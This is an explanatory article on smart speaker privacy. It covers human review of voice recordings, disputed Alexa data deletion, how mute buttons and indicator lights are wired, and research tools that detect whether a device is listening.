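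Google replied that its experts reviewed only about 0.2% of audio clips, and that these weren't linked to personal information. If a device made 240 recordings a month, as Amazon's figures imply for an Alexa device, and Google picked clips at random, reviewers would listen to about six of them a year. Google replaced the user's name with a serial number, but the clips contained names and addresses. The journalists used these to find some of the speakers and play them their own recordings, and a couple in Waasmunster recognized their son and grandchild. Reviewers often learned who was talking because their job required them to look up the spelling of names and addresses.

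In January 2019, Apple put up a billboard in Las Vegas that read "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone". When people asked Siri whether it was always listening, it answered, "I only listen when you're talking to me". On July 26 that year, The Guardian reported that contractors around the world were grading Siri recordings, which Apple's consumer privacy documents didn't explicitly disclose. An anonymous contractor said accidental recordings were the most sensitive, and that the Apple Watch and HomePod made them most often. The watch could turn on Siri when it was raised and detected speech. Some of its clips lasted 30 seconds, and the contractor described hearing doctors with patients, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. The recordings came with location, contact details and app data.

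Apple said graders heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations, mostly clips of a few seconds, with no Apple ID attached. At the time, Amazon and Google customers could opt out of some uses of their recordings, but Apple customers could only turn Siri off.

Both companies first defended the practice and then apologized. In July, Google wrote in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that review by language experts was a critical part of building speech technology. By September, it had written in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that it had fallen short of its standards in making the use of data easy to understand, and that it had paused human transcription worldwide. According to Android Central's *Google updates policies to not store Assistant audio data by default*, Google would store audio only for customers who turned on the Voice & Audio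 Activity setting, where it now told them that people might listen. Today, Google tells customers on its privacy page that the reviewers include third parties.

Apple went further. *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), which Apple published on August 28, confirmed that the company had suspended grading. In the apology, as quoted in MacRumors (2019), Apple promised to keep no audio of Siri requests by default and to use recordings only from people who opted in, though it would still use computer-generated transcripts. Consumer Reports (2019) added that Apple's own employees would now do the listening and would delete recordings that Siri had made by accident.

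The industry's defense of human review is better than the headlines suggested. Speech recognition has to cope with barking dogs and people who change their minds halfway through a sentence, and somebody has to correct the software's mistakes. Richard Ford, then chief scientist at the security company Forcepoint, told Newcomb that companies could pay volunteers instead, but that realistic data probably had to come from real homes. Review is also one of the ways a company learns about false activations. Apple's graders had to mark whether each activation was deliberate or accidental, which meant listening to recordings that Siri should never have made. The need for review doesn't explain why customers had to learn about it from journalists.

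### When something only seemed to end

Also in 2019, security researchers showed that third-party apps for voice assistants could seem to close while they went on listening. These were demonstrations, so they aren't evidence that anyone had used the trick on customers. But they do show that the usual sign that an app has closed, after which people go back to talking freely, can be false.

Until mid-2019, when customers deleted an Alexa recording, Amazon allegedly deleted the audio but kept a transcript in other storage and used it to improve its products. The US Department of Justice made this allegation in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. According to the complaint, Amazon told customers that they could delete their recordings "one by one, all at once",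 or automatically. When someone chose "delete recording", both the play button and the written text disappeared from the screen.

Part of this had come out in May 2019, when Senator Coons asked Amazon whether there were transcripts that users couldn't delete. Amazon (2019) replied that it already removed transcripts from Alexa's "primary storage systems" and had "an ongoing effort" to make sure that none remained in the others. Amazon thus came close to admitting that some did remain, eleven months after telling the same senator that deleting recordings in the app removed them from its server. The earlier statement could be literally true, since a transcript isn't a voice recording, but few customers would draw that distinction after watching both disappear.

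The FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information that July, and in September Amazon began offering automatic deletion of recordings. Amazon still kept recordings indefinitely by default when the government filed its complaint.

Amazon wrote to the senators in July 2018 that only select individuals could access the recordings. But the government alleged that about 30,000 employees had access from August 2018 to September 2019, that roughly half of them had no business need for it, and that many didn't work on Alexa products at all.

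The government alleged that Amazon discovered in February 2018 that it was keeping location data from the Alexa app that customers had asked it to delete. Amazon treated the problem as corrected that October, found in April 2019 that it wasn't, and took corrective action that September, but kept finding more deletion errors until early 2022. If that account is right, Amazon was mistaken for months about what it had deleted. The government also pointed out that customers had no way to determine whether Amazon had carried out their requests.

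Amazon settled for $25 million, so no court ruled on the allegations. Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings* reported that the company disputed the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court's order bars Amazon from misrepresenting how it keeps or deletes voice data, and requires it to delete children's profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent asks to keep them.

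### "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", 2025

Some Echo owners could keep their recordings from being uploaded, not just delete them. With "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" turned on, the device processed spoken requests itself. Only the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 offered this setting, and only to US customers who used them in English (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*).

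On March 14, 2025, Amazon told users of the setting by email that it would end in two weeks. The company said it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud" (The Washington Times, 2025). On March 28, Amazon switched any device that still had the setting on to "Don't Save Recordings". From then on, the device sent every request to Amazon, which deleted the audio after processing it. Amazon also deleted these customers' saved recordings and turned off voice ID, the feature that recognizes who is speaking. Customers who wanted personalization now had to let Amazon keep their recordings (The Conversation, 2025).

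The names of the two settings sound alike, and even news reports confused them. KIRO 7's *Amazon drops ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ setting with AI upgrade* described the old setting as one that stopped Amazon from saving recordings in the cloud, which is closer to what its replacement does. Under the old setting, Amazon never received the audio, so customers didn't need to trust it to delete anything. The new setting depends entirely on Amazon deleting recordings, which the government had accused it of failing to do two years earlier.

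Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of users had turned the old setting on. KIRO 7's report doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all Echo users or only of those whose devices offered the setting. If it is a share of all users, it is low partly because most of them couldn't have turned the setting on. With over 100 million devices sold, even a share that small could mean tens of thousands of households, presumably those most concerned about where their voice recordings went.

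Amazon's stated reason explains why the new features need its servers, but not why a speaker that could already set a timer without uploading anyone's voice had to stop doing so for people who didn't want those features. The likelier explanation is cost, since Amazon would have had to maintain a second way of processing speech for very few customers. It told reporters that it was focusing on the privacy tools people use most. That is an ordinary business decision, but owners who had chosen their device for this setting had to accept the change or give up voice requests.

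A less conspicuous reversal involves Follow Up Mode, which keeps the speaker listening briefly after each answer. In June 2019, Amazon assured Coons that customers had to turn the mode on themselves, but it now turns it on for those who join Alexa+. Amazon never promised to keep the old default, but Alexa+ customers who still rely on the 2019 answer would be wrong about when their speaker is listening.

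### What a mute button would have prevented

The table sorts these cases by what failed, and assumes a mute button that really does cut off the microphone.

| Case | What failed | Would muting have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Home Mini, 2017 | Hardware: the touch panel registered presses that nobody made | Yes, while muted |
| Echo in Portland, 2018 | Detector, followed by errors in speech recognition | Yes, while muted |
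| Nest Secure, 2019 | Disclosure | No, because owners didn't know there was a microphone |
| Human review, 2019 | Disclosure and handling after upload | Only for accidental recordings |
| Apps that seemed to close, 2019 | Closest to disclosure: the user got a false sign that the app had ended | Yes, if the user muted the device afterwards |
| Deleted Alexa data, 2023 complaint | Handling after upload | No |
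| "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", 2025 | Promise withdrawn after sale | No |

An assurance that applies only "while muted" leaves out most of the time people own a speaker, because a muted speaker can't hear its wake word and people who want to use one usually leave the microphone on. Muting works well only when somebody already knows that a conversation is private. The Portland couple had no reason to press the button before discussing their floors.

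A visible microphone switch on the Nest Secure's keypad might have helped even if nobody used it, because it would have shown every owner that there was a microphone inside.

Owners did not discover any of these problems by watching the light. Russakovskii's speaker flashed thousands of times a day, but he noticed only when it interrupted his television. In the other cases, people learned what had happened from a phone call, an announcement, a reporter, a senator's question or an email.

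### The makers' side

Makers can fairly say that none of these cases shows a company secretly recording people around the clock. The Home Mini came closest, but it had a faulty part, and Google dealt with the problem within a day of hearing about it. That case also counts somewhat against constant secret recording, since one customer with a web browser found the evidence in a log two days after plugging the speaker in. A company that wanted to hide its recordings wouldn't list them in a log, but the researchers who measured speakers' network traffic in 2019 and 2020 didn't rely on the log alone, and they found no evidence of constant recording either.

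The argument that makers had disclosed their practices is weaker. Customers could agree to let a company store their recordings without expecting a stranger to transcribe them, and Google and Apple conceded much of this in their apologies. Makers did tell customers that they stored recordings, and Amazon openly said that it trained its systems on them. VRT NWS also acknowledged that Google's terms covered storage clearly.

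Amazon also argued that it had no reason to want stray audio. It told the senators in 2018 that processing speech not meant for Alexa "is costly, provides no value to Amazon", and makes the product worse. The cost is a convincing reason not to stream whole evenings of conversation, since Amazon would have to pay to process hours of talk to find a few requests. But "no value" is an overstatement. In the same letter, Amazon wrote that it used data from customers' devices to improve wake-word detection and reduce false responses, and examples of speech that woke a device by mistake are useful for that.

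## What does the mute button do inside the device, and what does the light prove?

Muting a smart speaker prevents accidental recording only if the button cuts off the microphone, and a hardware mute and a software mute can feel the same to press.

### Three ways to build a mute control

A microphone needs power, and its signal has to reach the processor. Many microphones also need a clock signal, a steady pulse that sets the pace at which they send data. Interrupting any of these stops the sound, but the simplest kind of mute button interrupts none of them. Pressing it changes the voltage on one of the processor's pins, and the processor's software responds by ignoring the audio. Anyone who controls the software can reverse this remotely, including the maker, an intruder and sometimes whoever has the companion app, and a bug can also reverse it.

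Other buttons control a latch, a small circuit that stays on or off until a signal flips it. The latch controls the microphone's power, so one press cuts the power and the next restores it. Nobody can reverse this mute remotely unless the processor also has a wire that can flip the latch back. An owner can't tell from the outside whether that wire exists, because the button works the same way with or without it.

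A sliding switch doesn't need the latch if its metal contacts are part of the power line. Moving the slider separates the contacts, and software can't reconnect them, so someone has to move the slider back by hand. But a maker can also wire a slider to the processor so that it only signals the software to mute, and the shape of the control doesn't reveal which circuit is behind it.

The Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition, a $59 open-source speaker that can process speech entirely within the home, has both a hardware and a software mute. The launch announcement, *The era of open voice assistants has arrived* (2024), says that the hardware slider physically cuts power to the microphone. The software mute is a separate button on the settings screen. Home Assistant's instructions say that this button stops working while the slider is in the muted position, so a housemate with access to the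 settings can undo the software mute but not the hardware one.

### Opening up the Echo

The Echo's button is the latch type, if Amazon's description is right. In its 2018 paper on Alexa, Amazon wrote that neither software nor a voice command can turn the microphones back on after someone presses the button. It also wrote that the circuit can power either the microphones or a dedicated red light on the button, but never both at once.

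The most thorough outside check was of the Echo Flex, a small speaker that plugs into a wall socket. In January 2021, a blogger called electronupdate took one apart to find out whether its mute button was real. Hackaday reported that the markings on the chips were confusing, and that a suspicious person wouldn't trust them anyway, so electronupdate removed the chips' packaging and examined the silicon. The three chips were a Schmitt trigger, which cleans up the messy signal from a mechanical button; a flip-flop, which is a common kind of latch; and a NAND gate, which combines two signals into one.

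Wearable Reviews' *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* (2021) reposted electronupdate's notes, which trace the button's signal through these parts and include a simplified circuit diagram. According to the notes, the button "appears to be very real and functional", and the microphones have no power when it glows red.

Other teardowns found similar parts but provide weaker evidence. iFixit's *Amazon Echo Teardown* lists a flip-flop on the microphone board of the first-generation Echo. Dorey found one in the third-generation Echo Dot that "appears to switch the microphones on and off" (*Echo Dot 3rd Gen Smart Speaker Teardown*) and inferred that the Echo Flex's flip-flop did the same job (*Amazon Echo Flex Teardown*). These are reasonable guesses based on the part. But a reader of Hackaday's *Taking A Peek Inside Amazon’s Latest Dot* (2019), which describes the Echo Dot's flip-flop,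 asked why it should be impossible to turn the microphone back on remotely. Another reader suggested an answer but pointed out that nobody had really traced the circuit.

Flip-flops of this type have extra pins that force the output on or off regardless of the button. If Amazon connected one of those pins to the processor, a program might be able to restore the microphone's power. Identifying the part shows that Amazon could have built a hardware mute, but confirming that it did requires tracing the wiring.

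A flip-flop loses its bit when the power is cut, which raises the question of whether a muted device stays muted. Amazon wrote that an Echo muted before it is unplugged will still be muted when the power returns, and Android Central's *How to disable the microphone on the Amazon Echo* says the same. But *Listen Up (+Down)*, an article about a hobbyist who modified an Echo Dot, describes the built-in mute as software and warns that the Dot restarts with its microphone on after even a brief power cut. Hackaday's *Alexa, Stop Listening To Me Or I’ll Cut Your Ears Off* (2021), about the same hobbyist, also calls the Echo's own control a software option.

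The two sides may be describing different models. Amazon's account of the circuit has more support, since electronupdate's tracing agrees with it. But if a muted Echo does stay muted through a power cut, the setting must be stored somewhere. Software could save it and switch the latch to "muted" at startup. That would be consistent with Amazon's promise only if the processor's wire can mute the microphones but not unmute them. Owners would have to trace the circuit to check this, but they can easily test which account of power cuts fits their own speaker by muting it, unplugging it, plugging it back in and seeing whether it responds to its wake word.

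### What a teardown proves

Electronupdate's work is good evidence about one Echo Flex and fairly good evidence about others from the same production run. Amazon could change the board in a later run without changing the product's name. Opening the chips also destroys them, so nobody can verify a speaker this way and then use it.

Still, a teardown stays valid longer than a study of network traffic, because Amazon can update the software on a speaker it has already sold but can't rewire the circuit board. If the processor had no way to unmute that Echo Flex in 2021, no software update since could have given it one.

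Home Assistant has made it easier for owners to check their own device. The case opens with ordinary screws and no clips. In June 2025, the project published the electrical schematic and circuit board layout (Home Assistant, *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here*, 2025). An owner with a cheap voltmeter could find the microphone's power line in these documents, move the slider and see whether the voltage disappears. This takes some skill, and most people won't bother, but it tests the owner's own unit and leaves it working.

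The usual test at home is to press the mute button and say the wake word. If the speaker doesn't respond, the mute is doing something, but this test can't distinguish a hardware mute from a software mute.

### Sonos, Google and Apple

The Sonos One, a speaker that supports Alexa, has a touch button that mutes its microphone. A customer wrote on the Sonos Community forum that setting up Alexa again in the app had turned a muted speaker's microphone back on. A Sonos employee confirmed that this happens when an owner first links the speaker to an Alexa account, even if it is muted. The employee added that the button "isn't a hardware switch that cuts off the circuit", which means the mute works in software. However, the employee said that Sonos had wired the microphone light to the microphone's power.

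Turning the microphone on during setup makes some sense, since someone who adds a voice assistant presumably wants to talk to it. But the customer complained that a microphone muted by hand shouldn't come back on over the network. If the app can unmute it that way, a bug or an intruder might also be able to.

Sonos later added a real switch. The Era 100 has one on the back, and Gillett writes in *The Essential Guide to Sonos Era 300 and Sonos Era 100* that it will "completely disconnect the microphones". According to the specifications in iFixit's *Power Socket*, a page about repairing the Era 100, the switch disconnects all power to the microphone hardware. This also prevents the speaker from using its microphones for Trueplay, a feature that adjusts the sound to the room.

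Google uses sliders as well. On a product page for the Nest Hub Max, a smart display, Google writes that the switch on the back "cannot be accessed remotely" and makes the microphones and camera "completely inoperable". This promise doesn't identify which wire the switch interrupts. Turning off only the camera takes a tap on the screen, so that control probably runs through software.

It is harder to tell how the mute switch works in Google's smaller speakers. iFixit's *Google Nest Audio Teardown* shows the switch on its own small board, connected to the rest of the speaker by a flexible cable. The cable could carry the microphone's power, or it could only signal the switch's position to the processor. Google's 2026 Home Speaker also has a physical switch, and HotHardware's *Google Home Speaker (2026) Review* notes that people can't operate it by voice. By contrast, Android Central wrote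 that older Google Home devices and the HomePod accept a spoken command to mute, so software could operate the mute on those devices.

Apple's HomePod has no physical switch for its microphone, according to iDownloadBlog. Owners can stop it listening for "Hey Siri" by saying "Hey Siri, stop listening" or changing a setting in an app. But Apple's *HomePod privacy and security* explains that touching and holding the top of the speaker still starts Siri, so the software can still use the microphone. The person who set up the HomePod can turn off that gesture, but only through a software setting. Anyone who wants to turn off the microphone without relying on software has to unplug the speaker.

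Apple built a much stronger control into its laptops. In October 2018, MacRumors (2018) reported that closing the lid of some MacBooks disconnected the microphone in hardware. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes how this works:

1. A sensor detects that the lid has closed, for example from a magnet or the angle of the hinge.
2. The sensor sends a signal directly to a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram.
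3. The circuit filters out brief flickers in the signal and may wait up to half a second.
4. It then blocks either the wires that carry the microphone's data or an input the microphone needs, such as its clock.

Apple says that no software can restore the microphone while the lid is closed, even software with full control of the operating system. If the lid sensor needs calibrating, the factory permanently locks its sensitive settings afterwards, because an intruder might otherwise be able to change what the sensor counts as "closed". Newer iPads also disconnect the microphone when somebody closes a compatible case. Apple's description covers all its laptops with the T2 security chip, but its list of those that disconnect the microphone "in hardware alone" leaves out the 15-inch MacBook Pro from 2018. On that model, the "hardware disconnect" apparently involved some software.

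The HomePod also went on sale in 2018, so its lack of a hardware mute looks like a design choice rather than a technical limit.

| Control | Could software undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Flex button | No | Amazon's description of its Echo circuits and a traced teardown of one unit |
| Home Assistant Voice slider | No | Maker's description and published schematic |
| Sonos One button | Yes | A customer's experience, confirmed by staff |
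| Sonos Era 100 rear switch | No, if it cuts power as described | Published descriptions |
| Google Nest Hub Max slider | No, according to Google | Maker's description |
| HomePod settings | Yes | Maker's instructions |
| MacBook lid (most models since 2018) | No | Maker's detailed description |

Only the first two rows are based on anything an outsider could trace. The other descriptions may still be true. A company that lied in print about a circuit would take a large legal and commercial risk, because anyone who opened the device might expose the lie.

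### "Muted" lights and "listening" lights

The red light on an Echo's mute button comes on when the microphone is off, while the white light on the Sonos One comes on when the microphone is live. These two designs can mislead people in opposite ways.

| What happens | A light that means "muted" | A light that means "listening" |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp burns out | The microphone always looks live | The microphone always looks off |
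| Somebody covers the lamp | The same | The same |
| An intruder fakes the signal | The lamp is lit while the microphone is live | The lamp is dark while the microphone is live |

A "muted" light is safer when it breaks than a "listening" light. The owner presses the mute button, sees no light and assumes that the microphone is still on, which is annoying but doesn't expose anything private. With a broken "listening" light, the owner assumes that the microphone is off and may say something private while it is on. Owners of a Sonos One, which has a "listening" light, can check for this fault by turning the microphone on and seeing whether the light comes on.

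If the microphone comes back on unexpectedly, people are more likely to notice a "listening" light coming on in a dark room than a red mute light going out. But somebody still has to be looking, and one customer on the Sonos forum didn't want to check every light in the house before each private conversation.

The light can also be too noticeable. In *Sonos One Microphone Light* (2018), a thread on the Sonos Community forum, owners complained that it kept them awake. Others recommended electrical tape, felt pads and dimming stickers, and one had put stickers on six speakers. A Sonos employee replied that owners could cover the light if they didn't mind not knowing the microphone's status. People are most likely to cover it in the bedroom, where they may have the most reason to check whether the microphone is on.

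### Which lights can software fake?

A light is the strongest evidence when it shares a circuit with the sensor. According to the same Sonos employee, no software update could keep the One's light off while the microphone has power. If that is true, an intruder could still turn on the microphone, but the light would come on too and show that the mute had failed. This partly makes up for the weakness of the button.

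In Amazon's circuit, the red light and the microphones can't have power at the same time, so a lit red light means that the microphones are off. An unlit light doesn't prove that they are on, because the lamp may have failed. This applies only to the dedicated light on the button. According to Android Central, a muted Echo also has a red ring, but software presumably chooses the ring's color, since it turns blue and green for other purposes. Amazon wrote that the Echo Show and Echo Spot display a red bar or ring on the screen in addition to the dedicated light. An intruder who controlled the software might be able to display the red ring or bar while the microphones were on, but could not do the same with the button light. Few owners are likely to know that the button light is better evidence than the ring or bar.

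Even the dedicated light can't rule out all recording. Readers of Hackaday's report on the Echo Flex suggested that a spy could hide a second microphone in the case or use the loudspeaker as a crude one. Hackaday thought it wasn't clear that these tricks would work. Someone would also have to tamper with the hardware or design it for spying, which is much rarer than a bug or a remote break-in.

The orange light on Google's 2026 Home Speaker probably works more like the Echo's ring than its button. Tom's Guide's *Google Home Speaker review* describes a single ring that turns white when the assistant is listening, several colors when it is thinking, and orange when the microphone is off. A program must choose at least some of those colors. Google may have wired the orange separately, but a user couldn't tell by looking at it.

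On the Home Assistant speaker, a red light is ambiguous even when everything works. According to Home Assistant's instructions, the lights nearest the loudspeaker turn red when the microphones are off. A newer version from Nabu Casa, the company behind the device, says the lights nearest the microphones turn red instead. According to Nabu Casa's *Status colors of the LEDs*, a red light nearest the loudspeaker means the volume is at zero. Owners can also customize the lights. The slider is more reliable because moving it to the muted position exposes a patch of red that software cannot change.

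Apple lets the person who set up a HomePod turn off the light that shows when Siri is active, according to Apple's *Change HomePod settings*. A dark HomePod might therefore be idle, or it might be sending a request to Apple with its light turned off. The same menu offers a chime, which would at least alert people who aren't looking at the speaker.

Software also controls the blue light on an Echo. The light is meant to show that the speaker is sending audio. A light wired to the microphone's power couldn't show this, because the microphone has power all day. In the 2020 laboratory studies, the light closely matched uploads. That is evidence of how the software behaved in those tests, but an altered program could behave differently.

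A new model can change what a light means. Sonos tells customers that on the Sonos One and other older models, a dark light means the microphone is disabled. On the Era 100, the light on top shows only whether voice control is on. According to Sonos' *Era 100*, when that light is dark, voice assistants aren't listening but other features can still use the microphones. An owner who replaced a One with an Era 100 and still took a dark light to mean the microphone was disabled would be wrong unless the switch on the back was also off.

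### What webcams taught makers

Some webcams could run with their light off because the light was not tied to the sensor. Makers responded by connecting the light to the camera's hardware, so that the light comes on whenever the camera is used, whatever the software does. By then, people had already learned to distrust the lights. A customer on the Sonos forum cited taped-over laptop cameras as the reason a light was no substitute for a switch.

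Apple's MacBook Neo, released in 2026, returns to a camera light drawn on the screen. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that the design prevents "any untrusted software" from using the camera without showing the light. Software that controls the screen could paint over an ordinary green dot, but in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), the developer Guilherme Rambo explains that a protected part of the chip draws this one, separately from the main operating system. He calls this "almost as secure" as a hardware light and adds that it also covers the microphone, which the camera lights on other MacBooks don't.

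The word "untrusted" limits Apple's promise. Apple writes the protected software, so the dot guards against intruders, but people still have to trust Apple to have written it correctly. A lamp on the sensor's power line requires less trust because no software controls it. On a smart speaker, though, such a lamp would be on all day, as it is on the Sonos One.

### What keeps running after someone presses mute

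A muted speaker can still play music, receive updates and carry out instructions from an app. Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device's Microphones On or Off* says that a muted Echo still recognizes voice commands made through the Alexa app or the Alexa Voice Remote. The phone or remote picks up those commands with its own microphone, which the Echo's button doesn't control.

On some products, mute also turns off sensors other than the microphone. The mute button on an Echo with a screen turns off both the microphones and the camera, as does the slider on the Nest Hub Max. Closing a MacBook's lid doesn't disconnect the camera, because Apple reasons that the camera can't see anything with the lid closed. The Home Assistant speaker has a port for extra sensors, such as an air-quality monitor, but the project describes the mute switch as cutting power only to the microphone.

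Mute doesn't delete anything already stored on the maker's servers, and it applies to only one device at a time. The Sonos customer whose speaker came back on had muted only the right-hand speaker of a stereo pair. Even if it had stayed muted, the left-hand speaker could still have picked up the same conversation.

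## Can someone outside the device measure whether it is listening?

Taking a speaker apart reveals little about what it does while its microphone is on. Other tests can be done without opening the device. A working microphone gives off a faint radio signal, and a device that sends what it picks up has to use a network. Researchers have built detectors for both the radio signal and the network traffic. These can be good at catching a device that is recording, but are much less useful for showing that a device is not recording.

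### Watching the network

Anyone who controls a home router can log the packets (small chunks of data) that each device sends. Encryption hides the packets' content but not their size, timing or destination, so an observer has to infer from those whether a device is sending audio.

This often works because a waiting speaker sends little data. In *LeakyPick*, Mitev, Pazii and colleagues (2020) found that idle Alexa devices sent a small burst of data every 20 seconds, a medium one every five minutes and a large one every ten hours. While capturing a request, a device continuously streams audio to Alexa's speech service at 256 kilobits per second (kbit/s).

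LeakyPick is a detector that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and costs less than $40 to build. It serves as the Wi-Fi access point for the devices it monitors. In its simpler mode, it adds up the data a device sends each second and raises an alarm if the rate stays above 23 kbit/s for five consecutive seconds. Its developers tested periods from one to eight seconds. Shorter periods make false alarms from background bursts more likely, while longer ones miss more speech. At five seconds, LeakyPick caught 96% of audio transmissions from an Echo Dot, a Google Home, a HomePod and a Hive security hub, and wrongly flagged 4% of other events.

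Because of the five-second rule, this mode would probably miss many of the false activations that people in the room are least likely to notice. When Amazon's servers reject a false activation, the Echo stops uploading after a second or two.

LeakyPick's other mode, which doesn't rely on a fixed rate, records a device's traffic in silence, then plays words through a small loudspeaker and records the traffic again. It sorts the packets by size and compares the two recordings with a t-test, a standard check of whether two samples differ. If the mix of packets changes after "Hey Google", the device has probably reacted. The method needs no prior information about the device, so it can expose microphones that the owner has forgotten or never knew about. Mitev and colleagues mention the undisclosed microphone in Google's Nest alarm as one reason for their work. But if Google was right that the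 microphone had never been on, LeakyPick wouldn't have found it.

In laboratory recordings, this mode detected 94% of transmissions, with 6% false positives. The team also collected 52 days of traffic from speakers in three homes, using light sensors on the speakers to log when they were active. In the home traffic, the mode detected 93% of transmissions, with 7% false positives.

With a 7% error rate, most alarms from all-day monitoring would be false, because a speaker is idle most of the time. LeakyPick compares 30-second stretches, and a day has 2,880 of them. If it wrongly flagged 7% of those, it would raise about 200 false alarms a day. A speaker that makes eight recordings a day, as Amazon's court figures imply for an average Alexa device, would add seven or eight real alarms, so fewer than one in 25 would be real. Mitev and colleagues recommend repeating the test several times before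 drawing a conclusion, which helps when LeakyPick plays the sounds itself but not with a single false activation during dinner.

Even a repeatable reaction shows only that the device sends something after a sound. A security camera might send a short alert that it detected noise. A device that doesn't react may not have been played the right sound. A Nest Protect smoke alarm sent nothing in response to any of the 50 common English words and nine wake words the team tried. That fits a product that doesn't respond to speech, but it doesn't rule out a response to something else.

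The team also searched for words that wake an Echo Dot by mistake and found 89, including "mixer" and "elector". They detected these activations from the speaker's light rather than its network traffic. Some of the words woke the speaker when Google's synthetic voice said them but not when a person did.

### Classifiers that know the device

Software trained on a particular assistant's traffic can be more accurate. Charyyev and Gunes (2021), in *Misactivation detection and user identification in smart home speakers*, trained classifiers to recognize false activations on four smart speakers. The classifiers scored 93% to 99% on a measure called area under the curve, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

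*Spying through your Voice Assistants* (Ahmed, Sabir and Das, 2023) describes a classifier that detects when somebody has used an assistant by examining four-second stretches of traffic to the servers the assistant normally contacts. It was 99.8% accurate for Alexa, 99.7% for Google Assistant and 99.5% for Siri. Fifteen people then used Alexa in a five-day study, while laptops, televisions and phones added background traffic. The classifier detected every use and raised no false alarms.

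This accuracy depends on knowing the device's normal traffic. Server names differ by region, and someone has to identify them by hand. If an intruder or the manufacturer made a speaker send audio to an unfamiliar server, a classifier that monitored only the usual ones could miss it. Classifiers also transfer poorly between brands. When Mitev and colleagues trained one on Alexa's traffic and tested it on Siri's, only about 35% of its detections were correct.

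Ahmed and colleagues designed their system as an attack. Someone watching a household's internet connection from outside can use it to tell when people talk to their assistant. In the five-day study, the system also identified which command they gave 77% of the time. A maker could protect customers by padding the traffic so that it always looked the same, but then the owner could no longer see when the speaker was sending audio.

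### An hour of talk in 54 kilobytes

All these detectors look for the traffic that audio produces, but a device could send text instead. People speak at around 150 words a minute, which comes to 9,000 words in an hour of constant talk. An English word takes about six bytes, counting the space after it, so the transcript is

9,000 × 6 = 54,000 bytes, or 54 kB.

Audio of the same hour, compressed to 16 kbit/s, takes up

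16,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 7,200,000 bytes, or 7.2 MB.

That is 133 times as much. At Alexa's 256 kbit/s, the hour of audio would be 115 MB. The assumed speaking rate is a little high for television, since the shows that Dubois and colleagues played to their smart speakers averaged 131 words a minute.

Sending the transcript steadily over the hour would take only 120 bits per second, about 1/190 of LeakyPick's threshold. An idle Alexa device sends 180 small bursts an hour, so it could send the whole transcript within the hour by adding 300 bytes to each burst. In the 2020 laboratory study, the HomePod's background traffic peaked at about 146 kB per second. At that rate, the transcript would take less than half a second to send.

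LeakyPick's statistical mode might detect the extra bytes if it had recorded the device's traffic before the transcripts began. If the device had been sending transcripts from the start, the extra bytes would already be part of the baseline.

Audio compressed to 16 kbit/s can also stay under the 23 kbit/s threshold. Mitev and colleagues replied that such heavy compression may make speech unsuitable for automatic recognition, and they expected the statistical mode to catch such a stream. The first argument isn't very reassuring, because mobile networks have carried intelligible phone calls at 12 or 13 kbit/s for decades.

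A device could also evade the test by delaying its uploads. LeakyPick assumes that a device uploads audio at once, which is reasonable for an assistant that has to answer promptly. It excludes devices that an attacker has altered to store recordings, on the grounds that such attacks need enough storage and have to be tailored to each device. But compressed speech doesn't need much storage. A spare gigabyte would hold about 139 hours of it at 16 kbit/s, and the device could send it days later, along with other data.

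None of this is evidence that any speaker secretly transcribes conversations, and the researchers who decrypted an Echo's traffic found no sign of hidden uploads. But some later Echo models could process spoken requests on the device, so the necessary hardware is no longer unusual. Low traffic is good evidence that a speaker isn't streaming ordinary audio at that moment, but very weak evidence that it isn't sending transcripts, which need much less data.

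Monitoring at the router also captures only the traffic that passes through it. A wearable that connects through its owner's phone mixes its data with everything else the phone sends, and that data may bypass the home's router by going over the mobile network. If a device records all day by design, there is no idle period to compare its traffic with.

### Picking up the microphone's clock

Another approach is to check the microphone itself. Most recent laptops have digital microphones, which convert sound into data inside their housing. They need a clock signal of about 1 to 4.8 MHz (million pulses per second) to do this, and they enter sleep mode when the clock slows below about 0.25 MHz. The cables and connectors that carry this signal act as weak antennas.

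In *TickTock*, Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) built a detector that picks up the leak from outside the case. It consists of a small probe, an amplifier, a $140 radio receiver and a Raspberry Pi. The prototype covers part of a table, but the team hopes to shrink it to the size of a USB stick.

Someone must first calibrate TickTock for each device model. They scan the case with the microphone on and off, looking for a frequency that appears only when it is on. Then they find the spot where the signal is strongest, which may be only a few square centimeters, and the probe stays there. The basic clock frequency is often too faint to detect, so the software looks for at least three of its harmonics, which are multiples of that frequency that a square pulse also produces.

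TickTock worked on 27 of 30 laptops. On those 27, it detected the microphone in 99.6% of readings taken while the microphone was on, and it raised no false alarms in 17,550 readings with the microphone off and no other audio running. Malware can't easily evade it, because the microphone can't work without the clock signal that TickTock detects. The three failures were all MacBooks, whose aluminum cases and short cables probably keep most of that signal from leaking out. The team tried ten more MacBooks with better laboratory equipment and still couldn't detect their microphones consistently.

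Results on other products were much less consistent.

| Type of device | Tested | Usable signal found |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 30 | 27 |
| Smartphones | 17 | 10 |
| Tablets | 7 | 5 |
| USB webcams | 8 | 4 |
| Smart speakers | 8 | 2 |

Some of the phones and webcams had analog microphones, which don't need a clock. A smart speaker's microphone is always on unless muted, so the team compared the speakers while they waited for a command and while they were muted. On a Facebook Portal Mini and a second-generation Google Nest Hub, the clock signal disappeared when the device was muted. On an Echo Show 5 and a Google Nest Mini, the team found no usable signal. On the other four speakers (the Google Home Mini, HomePod mini, Lenovo Smart Clock and Mi Smart Clock), a signal that looked like a microphone clock continued during mute.

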